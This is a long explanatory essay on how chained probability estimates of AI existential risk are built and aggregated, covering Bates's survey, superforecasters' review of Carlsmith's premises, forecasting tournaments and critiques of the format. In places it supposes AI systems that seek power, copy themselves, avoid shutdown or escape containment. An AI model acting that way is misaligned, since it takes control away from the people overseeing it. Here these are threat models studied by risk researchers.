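The right-hand side contains only the average of each factor, so making a factor more uncertain without changing its average does not change the answer.

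If a chain has two steps, each with a probability of 50%, the product is 25%. If each step is instead equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is then 9%, but the average is still 25%. One low factor is enough to make a chain's product low, but a chain in which every factor is high can raise the average enough to offset several low products.

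Bates's survey shows the same thing. A reader predicted that the mean of the simulated chains would match the product of the ordinary means of the six steps. Bates calculated that product and got 9.74%, compared with a simulated mean of 9.65%. He attributed the small difference to missing answers.

In the astronomical case, by contrast, one unknown rate applies to 100 billion stars, and the chance that all of them are empty is not proportional to that rate. An empty Galaxy is far more likely if the rate is equally likely to be zero or two in a billion than if it is known to be one in a billion. But the chance that one particular star, chosen in advance, has a civilisation is one in a billion in both cases, and a catastrophe on Earth is like that single star. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, drew a similar contrast in a comment on Schukraft's announcement. He thought it made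 perfect sense to separate the expected number of civilisations from the chance that there are none, but at first saw almost no sense in treating a probability the same way. After rereading the essay, he found it more reasonable as a way of combining survey answers.

The astronomical reasoning could still apply to an estimate that counted AI systems one by one. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one almost certainly would. If they instead all shared an unknown rate, equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only about 50%. Bates acknowledged that his chain treats AGI as if people will build only one, but his respondents gave probabilities for the overall outcome, not a rate per system.

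The headline figure of 1.6% does not fit the distribution it came from. In 7.6% of the chains, the risk was above 35%. If shares of chains are the probabilities of living in different kinds of world, as Bates described them, the high-risk worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

The reader who pointed this out asked Bates how he could accept the survey's answers and still arrive at 1.6%. Bates replied that most respondents were wrong because they had given single numbers when they were uncertain, and that low values compound and high ones cannot make up for them. But someone who is unsure about a step and answers with the average of its possible values has already accounted for that uncertainty.

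### Where the fall to 1.6% came from

Bates's method differs from a plain average of people's conclusions in two ways. It mixes answers from different people, and it uses the geometric mean of odds. Figures that he gave to readers in the comments make it possible to separate the effects:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers, multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
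| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Most of the fall from 17.3% to 1.6% comes from changing the type of average, whichever change is made first. Mixing the answers first lowers the ordinary mean by a factor of 1.8, to 9.6%, and changing the average then lowers the figure by a factor of six, to 1.6%. In the opposite order, changing the average lowers the figure by a factor of 7.5, and mixing lowers it by a factor of 1.4.

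In the essay, Bates compared the 1.6% with the 18.7% in his survey table and attributed the difference to uncertainty. But he used the geometric mean of odds for both, averaging before multiplying to get 18.7% and after multiplying to get 1.6%. This average moves towards whichever answers are closest to 0 or 1. For 60% and 99.9%, it gives 97.5%, while the ordinary mean is 80%. For 40% and 0.1%, it gives 2.5%, while the ordinary mean is 20%. Most answers about individual steps were high, so averaging each step first gave high factors and a product about twice what ordinary means give. Most of the products were low, so averaging them pulled the result down to 1.6%. When a reader asked about the table, Bates admitted that changing method partway through was "a tiny bit naughty", and said he was following what others had done.

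People's answers were also much less consistent than the table suggests. Multiplying each person's six answers before averaging gives a geometric mean of odds of 2.3%, a tenth of the 23.2% they gave when asked directly. A few people with very low products probably account for much of this gap. Bates thought the answers were fairly consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%. He also agreed that almost all of his respondents put the overall risk above 1.6%, the number he presented as their community's best guess. The lowest of the 44 answers to Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk was also above that number, at 1.9%.

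### Answers that belong together

The effect of mixing is easiest to see with two people who disagree about everything. A reader imagined that Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each one 99%. Aida's chain multiplies to one in a million and Bjorn's to 94%. Someone who trusts them equally could combine their views in several ways:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
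|---|---|---|
| Either Aida or Bjorn is right about every step | 47% | 0.4% |
| Each step's answer comes from either of them at random | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The 2.6% comes from using the average answer, 54.5%, for each of the six steps and multiplying. Only one in 64 mixed chains takes all six answers from Bjorn, but that chain accounts for more than half of the 2.6%.

The choice between 47% and 2.6% depends on why Aida and Bjorn disagree. If their six disagreements are unrelated, each person could be right about some steps and wrong about others, and 2.6% is correct. If the disagreements all come from one underlying question, such as how quickly AI will advance, whoever is right about the first step is probably right about the rest, and 47% is the better answer.

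In that case, once the first step has happened, the chance of the second rises from 54.5% to about 91%. The first step was almost ten times as likely on Bjorn's view as on Aida's, so Bjorn's view should now get about 91% of the weight. If each earlier step has happened, the chance is 98% for the third step and about 99% for each of the last three. Multiplying the chances of all the steps gives 47%. Using 54.5% for every step repeats the mistake in the example of the jar that might hold only red beans.

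The reader thought that real disagreements about AI risk were partly of this kind, because some people are more optimistic than others about nearly everything. Bates replied that correlations between answers in his survey were more common than chance would produce, but were too weak to change his conclusion and mostly involved the question about alignment. He conceded that if the essay had a critical flaw, it was probably here.

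Other figures he gave suggest that the correlation mattered. Of the 42 respondents, ten gave a total of 19 answers below 10%, and three of them gave three or more each. If those 19 answers had been scattered at random among the respondents, the expected number of people with three or more would have been only about 0.3. Mixing breaks up these clusters and spreads the low answers over more chains, so about 38% of mixed chains would contain an answer below 10%, compared with about 24% of respondents who gave one.

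Bates also thought 0.4% summarized Aida's and Bjorn's views better than 47%, because the ordinary mean is almost the same whether Aida's figure is one in a million or 1%. The mean would indeed differ by only half a percentage point, but the difference between those two figures hardly matters for a bet on the event.

Steps can also depend on each other regardless of who is answering. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards fail: technical limits on AI, a ban on research, alignment and human oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the product is 6.25%. But people may need aligned AI to oversee powerful AI. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, they are useless once alignment has failed, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50%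 to 25% and the risk rises to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on alignment and another third on a research ban, the risk rises to 10.4%.

These equal shares are arbitrary, and Grossi notes that the principle behind them is controversial. Someone who had already imagined the earlier failures when choosing 50% for oversight would have no reason to change that estimate. But the example shows how easily an estimator can give a safeguard the same chance of working that it would have had if the others had worked, which makes the risk look too low.

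### Forecasts and possible worlds

Bates's critics disagreed about the geometric mean. In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline should have been the ordinary mean, which he gave as 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla thought treating the steps as independent was the more serious mistake. He would have combined each person's overall estimate using the geometric mean of odds, though he doubted that a survey of this kind was strong evidence. His method gives 2.3% if each overall estimate is the product of a person's answers, and 23.2% if it is the figure that person gave directly.

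Sevilla had recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, partly because it had done well in practice. Satopää and colleagues (2014) tested several methods on the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about world politics, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the ordinary mean and the median. On about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its advantage over the ordinary mean was small, with a Brier score of 0.116 compared with 0.122. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130.

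The method makes sense when some forecasters know things that others don't. Very low estimates hardly change the ordinary mean but do affect this method's result, so it makes better use of an insider's knowledge if the insider really is well informed.

Sevilla also valued the geometric mean's consistency. Suppose two forecasters have odds of 1 and 1/100, and both agree that new evidence should multiply the odds by ten. The geometric mean of their odds gives combined odds of 1, or a probability of 50%, whether they combine their forecasts before or after considering the evidence. The ordinary mean of their probabilities gives 77% if they combine first and 50% if they combine afterwards. Giving more weight to the forecaster whose view the evidence supports could remove this discrepancy, but a simple average keeps the weights equal.

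Sanders pointed out that a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%. Sevilla replied that anyone who answers 0% is not taking the question seriously, and that the ordinary mean has the opposite problem. If one forecaster out of ten answers 90%, the mean is at least 9%, even if the other nine answer 0%. He suggested replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones to limit the influence of outliers.

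But Sevilla's guide recommends the ordinary mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another. For instance, someone might estimate when advanced AI will arrive if it develops from today's methods, and again if it comes from copying human brains. At most one of these assumptions will turn out to be true, so neither estimate is a forecast that takes everything into account. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities more generally. In its example, two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and nobody knows which of them to trust. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

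Each of Bates's simulated chains combines answers from several people, so none of them is anyone's forecast. He described them as worlds that people might be living in, only one of which can be real. On that description, Sevilla's exception applies and the answer is 9.65%. If the aim is to combine the opinions of 42 forecasters, there is no reason to mix their answers first. The 1.6% figure comes from treating the chains as possible worlds and then averaging them as if they were forecasts.

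Using the geometric mean of odds can lead someone to refuse a favorable bet. In one simple game, a player tosses two coins and wins $80 if both land heads, but otherwise loses $20. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player thinks both rates are equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, so the player gains $5 per game on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds would put the chance of winning at 9%, expect to lose $11, and refuse to play.

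Bates accepted that there was a reasonable case for the ordinary mean. He only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and regarded both as incomplete summaries of the distribution. He compared relying on a single average to selling trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number per person. He also noted that the contest's rules allowed entrants to use a different conception of probability from the Future Fund's.

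### What a distribution still adds

Bates was right that two situations with the same average risk can call for different decisions. He gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that an electrician called Smith did dangerous work in some houses in the area. Houses that Smith wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have 1%. The chance that Smith wired this house must be about 18% for the average to be 10%.

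Suppose a fire would cost $100,000, and rewiring the house would cost $8,000 and reduce this year's risk to 1%. If the owner can't find out who did the wiring, the chance of a fire is 10%, and rewiring is slightly better than doing nothing, with an expected cost of $9,000 instead of $10,000. If the owner can find out first, the house needs rewiring only 18% of the time, and the expected cost falls to about $2,500. Asking about Smith is therefore worth about $6,500, but it would be worth nothing if every house had the same 10% risk.

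For the same reason, Bates wanted funders to spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. People might give up many of AI's economic benefits to avoid disaster if the risk is high, but rely on lighter precautions and respond forcefully if something goes wrong if it is low. He compared the answers in chains with a risk below 3% to those in chains with a risk above 35%, and concluded that one of the most useful things to learn was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power. The difficulty of alignment was also informative, because many of the low-risk chains had less than a 20% chance that alignment is hard, while almost none of the high-risk ones did.

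This advice requires a distribution over facts that somebody could discover, though it does not depend on the figure of 1.6%. A reader described several ways to split the same 10% risk, such as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. All three correctly describe some process that ends in a 10% chance of disaster, but they are useful for planning only if they correspond to something like Smith's wiring, which someone can check before deciding what to do.

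It also matters whether people can influence the fact in question. Suppose experts give a 75% chance that making AI safe will be hopeless. If this depends only on the nature of intelligence, safety research may have little chance of helping. If it depends on whether careless companies can build the most powerful systems, governments might be able to stop them.

The survey could not make either distinction, because it asked for single numbers. One respondent might give a step 50% because it depends on something like a coin toss. Another might give it 50% but think that the true chance is either 1% or 99%, and that a few years of research would show which. Research would be far more useful if the second respondent is right, yet their answers look identical in Bates's data. If all 42 people had answered 50% for the second reason, his simulation would have shown no spread. To find out how much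 research could reveal, a survey would have to ask people what they expect to learn and how far it would change their answers.

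## Chain estimates checked against direct judgement and events

Bates asked people directly for the overall risk from AI, and their average answer was about ten times the figure he got by multiplying each person's estimates for six steps. The survey can't show which figure is closer to the truth, but two other kinds of evidence might help. People with a measured record of good forecasts have worked through the same steps, and events have begun to test the early steps of some chains.

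### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

The company Good Judgment provides forecasts by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2022 the Future Fund arranged for it to review Carlsmith's report. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which backed the fund, then collapsed, and Open Philanthropy paid for the review under a $231,000 contract.

Twenty-one superforecasters first gave their probabilities separately. They then moved to a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them and they could question each other's views. Everyone had a last chance to revise in May 2023. These are the medians of the final answers:

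| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Product of their medians so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
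| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | |

The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were more confident that people would cope with them. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

Their overall figure of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could happen even if every superforecaster multiplied perfectly. Suppose three people estimate two steps:

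| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Cleo | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 4% |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 1%, but the median of the three products is 4%. These figures would match if the three people's estimates fell in the same order on both steps. They differ because Ann and Ben each gave a low estimate for one step and a high one for the other. Something similar could easily have happened with Carlsmith's last two premises, since someone who counts only the most extreme outcomes as a permanent loss of power will give the fifth premise a low probability and the sixth a high one.

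It is also unclear whether the 1% is a direct judgement. It is the median of the superforecasters' overall figures, which they may have calculated from their own six answers. Carlsmith's earlier reviewers filled in a very similar survey, which did not require the total to equal the product. Of the ten who followed his premises closely, all but Kokotajlo gave totals that match their products, apart from rounding.

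The superforecasters' survey therefore included a description of the multiple-stage fallacy and an extra question about whether multiplying had given each person a significantly different answer from a direct estimate, and in which direction. Only the replies to this question, which the group medians leave out, could show whether the format had lowered anyone's estimate.

When asked a differently worded question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that people develop AGI by 2070. They gave that assumption a 40% chance, so the probability of both is about 2.4%. This is more than twice the 1%, but the two answers are compatible because the second question covers another 130 years and does not require Carlsmith's particular sequence of events.

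The 40% is harder to reconcile with the 80% that the same group gave Carlsmith's first premise. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith was unsure whether they differ enough to explain the gap. If the superforecasters had given his first premise 40%, the product of their estimates would have halved.

Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little. The arguments in the reviews had not changed his mind much, and he did not know how far to trust the superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He also thought that the sixth premise was largely a matter of ethics, on which skill at forecasting gives no special authority. Using his 95% for that premise would raise the product of the superforecasters' medians to 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his own figure.

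### Eight weeks of argument

Asking for one overall probability does not make people agree. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

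| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

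The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart. Both thought powerful AI was very likely this century. Dividing each group's final figure by its probability of powerful AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. As in Carlsmith's chain, nearly all the disagreement was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

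One of the best questions they found was whether, by 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems) or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, so most of their disagreement will probably remain after the early evidence is in.

The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The chain rule gives some support to the sceptics' caution, since a long argument holds only if every step does. One reader suggested that the worried group had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while sceptics can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another reader replied that this does not make long arguments more reliable, and that failing to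 persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. But a flaw in one argument for danger does not show that AI is safe, because there may be other routes to the same outcome.

### Ten conditions for 2043

Some chains will be tested much sooner. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, multiplied ten probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less and is already used on a large scale.

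| By 2043, given the earlier events | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AI costs under $25 for each hour of human work it replaces | 16% | 3.8% |
| People develop cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
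| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The judges' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45%. Ten factors must average 79% for their product to reach even 10%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". They argued in its defence that the steps were general enough to cover every plausible route and that the probabilities were properly conditional. For example, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, and would face a higher risk of war because countries that were falling behind might lash out.

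One critic noted that the conditioning seemed to fail for the 30% risk from war, which came partly from the possibility that China would invade Taiwan and cut off most of the world's AI chips. But by that point in the chain, the world is already expanding chip production massively, so it should depend less on Taiwan. One of the two replied that their figure might be too high because they had relied too much on where factories are now.

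The same critic objected that the last five factors allow surprises only to slow progress. If three kinds of surprise each had a 5% chance of putting a lagging world back on schedule, the estimate would be about 14% instead of 0.4%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 3%. The critic accepted that a surprise is unlikely to make up for a delay of several decades. But when the product is only 0.4%, even a small chance of a route the estimate leaves out can be larger.

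### The record to December 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that the necessary algorithms would be invented at only 60%, because AI had failed for years at jobs that seemed simple. They concluded that something fundamental was missing. Nobody could make a simulated nematode worm crawl or eat, though the real animal has just 302 neurons. Companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars. Radiologists were in short supply seven years after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training new ones.

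Since then, AI has improved very quickly at software work. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human labour, that a model completes half the time. That length doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. With 16 years still to go, 60% now looks too low.

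It should not yet be close to 100%, because the two had in mind a higher reliability than succeeding half the time. METR also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The second factor, learning speed, depends on how quickly an AI can gather experience. An AI chef that learns from each soufflé before baking the next can't bake a hundred any faster than a human chef. People take 20 to 30 years to learn many skilled jobs this way, so an AI that learned like a person would miss the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, or many copies learning in parallel might avoid this delay, and they put the chance of that at 40%.

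So far the answer depends on the task. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, has greatly improved models at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It is harder to use for tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, such as choosing a research direction. Sanders had already argued that learning some things faster than humans does not mean learning everything faster, and pointed out that self-driving cars were taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. The 40% should probably rise, but this factor is still unsettled.

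The third factor, running cost, received the lowest estimate of the ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that on the hardware of 2023, an AI that needed as much computation as a human brain might cost $1 million an hour. Reducing that to $25 would take an improvement of nearly five orders of magnitude, and they expected no more than about two from hardware within 15 years. The rest would have to come from AI needing less computation than a brain. They were very unsure how much it would need, and gave an 80% chance that the amount would be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction.

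The cost of a given level of AI performance has since fallen much faster than cheaper hardware alone would allow. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of computing. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

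At 13-fold a year, a cost of $1 million would fall to $25 in a little over four years. At 4.7-fold a year, the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found two years after a model first reached a given score, it would take about seven. The price can only be measured for things that AI can already do, so neither figure is a forecast for transformative AGI. Readers also pointed out that AI companies may be selling at a loss, and that real work includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval. Even so, the 16% now looks the most pessimistic of the three figures, because it was based on an expectation that hardware limits would matter a great deal.

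Sanders made some predictions that can be checked before 2043. In 2023 he listed things he thought would not exist by 2030, including AI drivers that work in any country, AI that cleans his home, AI swimming instructors, and AI that can do all of his job at OpenAI as it was in 2023. Progress on software tasks is most likely to prove the last of these wrong. If only that prediction failed, it would be strong evidence against his low figures for software and much weaker evidence against the 60% for robots.

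### When an early step comes true

If the algorithms were certain and nothing else changed, the product would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%. It would rise to 1.7% if fast learning were also certain, and to 10.4% if cheap running costs were too. This calculation is correct if people learn only that the three events have happened, because the later probabilities are already conditional on them.

In practice, people also learn when and how the events happened. The 60% estimate for robots averages over different arrival dates for cheap AGI, such as 2030 and 2042. If it arrived in 2030, engineers would have 13 years to build the robots, compared with one year if it arrived in 2042, so 60% would probably be too low.

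The chance of making enough chips also depends on why running costs are low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that making enough chips would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Suppose that, given low running costs, there is a one in three chance that AGI needs few wafers, in which case the chance of making enough chips is 90%. Otherwise it is 24%. The weighted average is their estimate of 46%. If costs fall because AGI needs little computation, the chance of making enough chips is 90%, and the product rises from 10.4% to about 20%.

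AI may also speed up the work behind later steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to Newsroom America, it found that the speed of AI progress there may have doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not take part in the project. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it.

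Faster research should raise the probabilities for robots and chips, though factories and power plants still take time to build. It might lower other probabilities, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to intervene as people came to fear for their jobs and safety, and rapid progress would make intervention more likely. So replacing the first few numbers with 100% isn't enough to update the chain, because the later ones would change too.

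The same applies to Carlsmith's first premise, to which he gave 65% in 2021. Given the progress since then and the more than 40 years left, about 95% is easier to defend. That change alone would raise his original total from 5.1% to 7.5%. But early arrival would also leave less time to learn how to align such systems. If that raised the third premise from 40% to 55%, the total would be 10.3%, and the second change would add more than the first. Researchers could instead learn from real systems that alignment is easier than he feared, which would lower the total.

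### Whether governments should use these numbers

No early result can directly test an estimate of the probability that humanity will permanently lose power. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should therefore ignore such estimates. They object to a government restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify to those affected. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to private companies using them.

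Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers use accident records to price car insurance, but they think no past case is similar enough to the extinction of humanity by AI. The second is to use a reliable theory, as physics helps to turn the frequency of small asteroid impacts into an estimate for large ones, but they think nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which other people then have to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and note that they vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

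A good record on other questions is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, each would have to make about a hundred million.

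Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get easier ones. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation the number needed would fall to about 100,000 forecasts under either score. That is still far more than anyone is likely to make, so the conclusion holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

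They do accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance at particular tasks or its effects on the economy, because forecasters can build up a track record on these. A chain estimate contains both kinds of question. Carlsmith's first premise and most of the conditions for 2043 are milestones, though often vaguely defined. His fifth premise is the kind of question they think nobody can answer reliably. Writing out the steps explains more to the public than giving only the 5% figure, but the total is no more reliable than its least reliable factor.

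The best reply came from a reader, who pointed out that the uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI development as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restriction is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if it is high.

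A government that refuses a precaution is also relying on a probability, even if it never states one. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth paying for when the risk is above 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups estimated the risk at 20% and 0.12%, so both would support the measure, and the government would not need to know which group was right. If the measure costs $1 trillion, the risk has to be above 10%, and only the group that estimated 20% would support it. The government would then have to choose between the two estimates, and it would struggle to justify its decision to people who believed the other.

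## Doubt about the structure of the chain: steps to survival and averages over models

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report changed his numbers but kept his six premises, in which a catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. Someone who thinks humanity will survive only if every step goes right would instead multiply the probabilities of each step going right, and could reach the opposite conclusion with numbers that look just as moderate. Modellers use the term structural uncertainty for doubt about whether they are multiplying the right factors in the right arrangement.

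### Soares's review of Carlsmith

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He worked from the shorter version of Carlsmith's argument, which has three premises:

| | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Alignment is hard | 35% | 95% |
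| Misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Much of this gap comes from disagreement about facts. Soares thought very few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the world would probably get no warning on that scale. He also doubted that people would use a warning. Covid-19 had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he bet that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. He suggested looking at how people reacted to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

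Soares also objected to the format. If people split an argument into n steps and try to look reasonably uncertain about each one, the answer tends towards 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the format. He thought he had made the same mistake. When he quickly assigned probabilities to all six premises, their product was 69%, not 77%.

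The 5% estimate is weak evidence for this suspicion. Carlsmith's three-premise version came out well below the 12.5% that habitually assigning 50% to each premise would give, though he had deliberately made it agree with the longer version.

Carlsmith had also rewritten the argument using the chance that each step goes well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this was no check at all, because in that version humanity survives if any one step goes well, so its result is just 1 minus the original result. He wanted a version in which survival requires several successes. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and handle it competently. He gave these conditions chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival. These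 were not his own estimates, but they look no less moderate than Carlsmith's.

### The same numbers joined differently

A description of an event is conjunctive if the event requires everything on a list to happen, and disjunctive if any one item is enough. Suppose a catastrophe has six requirements, each with a 60% chance of being met given that the earlier ones were. Its probability is 0.6^6, or about 4.7%. If survival has the six requirements instead, with the same probabilities, then failing any one of them means catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is about 95.3%. The result therefore depends on which outcome has the six requirements, as well as on the six numbers.

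Most real situations probably lie somewhere between the two. Take six independent problems, each with a 50% chance of occurring, and vary how many it takes to cause a catastrophe:

| Problems needed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All six | 1.6% |
| At least five | 10.9% |
| At least four | 34.4% |
| At least three | 65.6% |
| At least two | 89.1% |
| Any one | 98.4% |

Moving down a row has more effect than any change to a single probability in the top row could. Making humanity certain to solve one of the six problems would only double the 1.6%, while letting it survive by solving any five of the six multiplies that figure by seven.

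Carlsmith replied that some events really are conjunctive, and that a good argument shows how conjunctive they are. He gave the example of predicting that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Splitting that prediction into parts and multiplying is the right way to see how unlikely it is. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for an argument about AI risk, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. If some underlying fact links several steps, he wanted to make it a premise of its own. For the 2016 nomination, that premise might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

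He also doubted that survival needs everything on Soares's illustrative list. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity still has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of the three conditions fails, its overall chance rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

To test any list of requirements for survival, we can ask what would happen if one failed and the others held. If people would probably still survive, it is not a requirement. Records of accidents and near misses with AI can help to answer this. If one safeguard often catches what another has missed, a catastrophe probably takes several failures. If single lapses regularly lead to serious harm, more things have to go right for people to survive. It also matters whether people with safe AI systems can contain a dangerous one, because if they can't, every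 capable developer has to avoid producing one. If 20 developers each independently have a 97% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all of them do is 54%. Another of Carlsmith's reviewers thought his premises made this easy to overlook, because they lead readers to picture one particular system going wrong.

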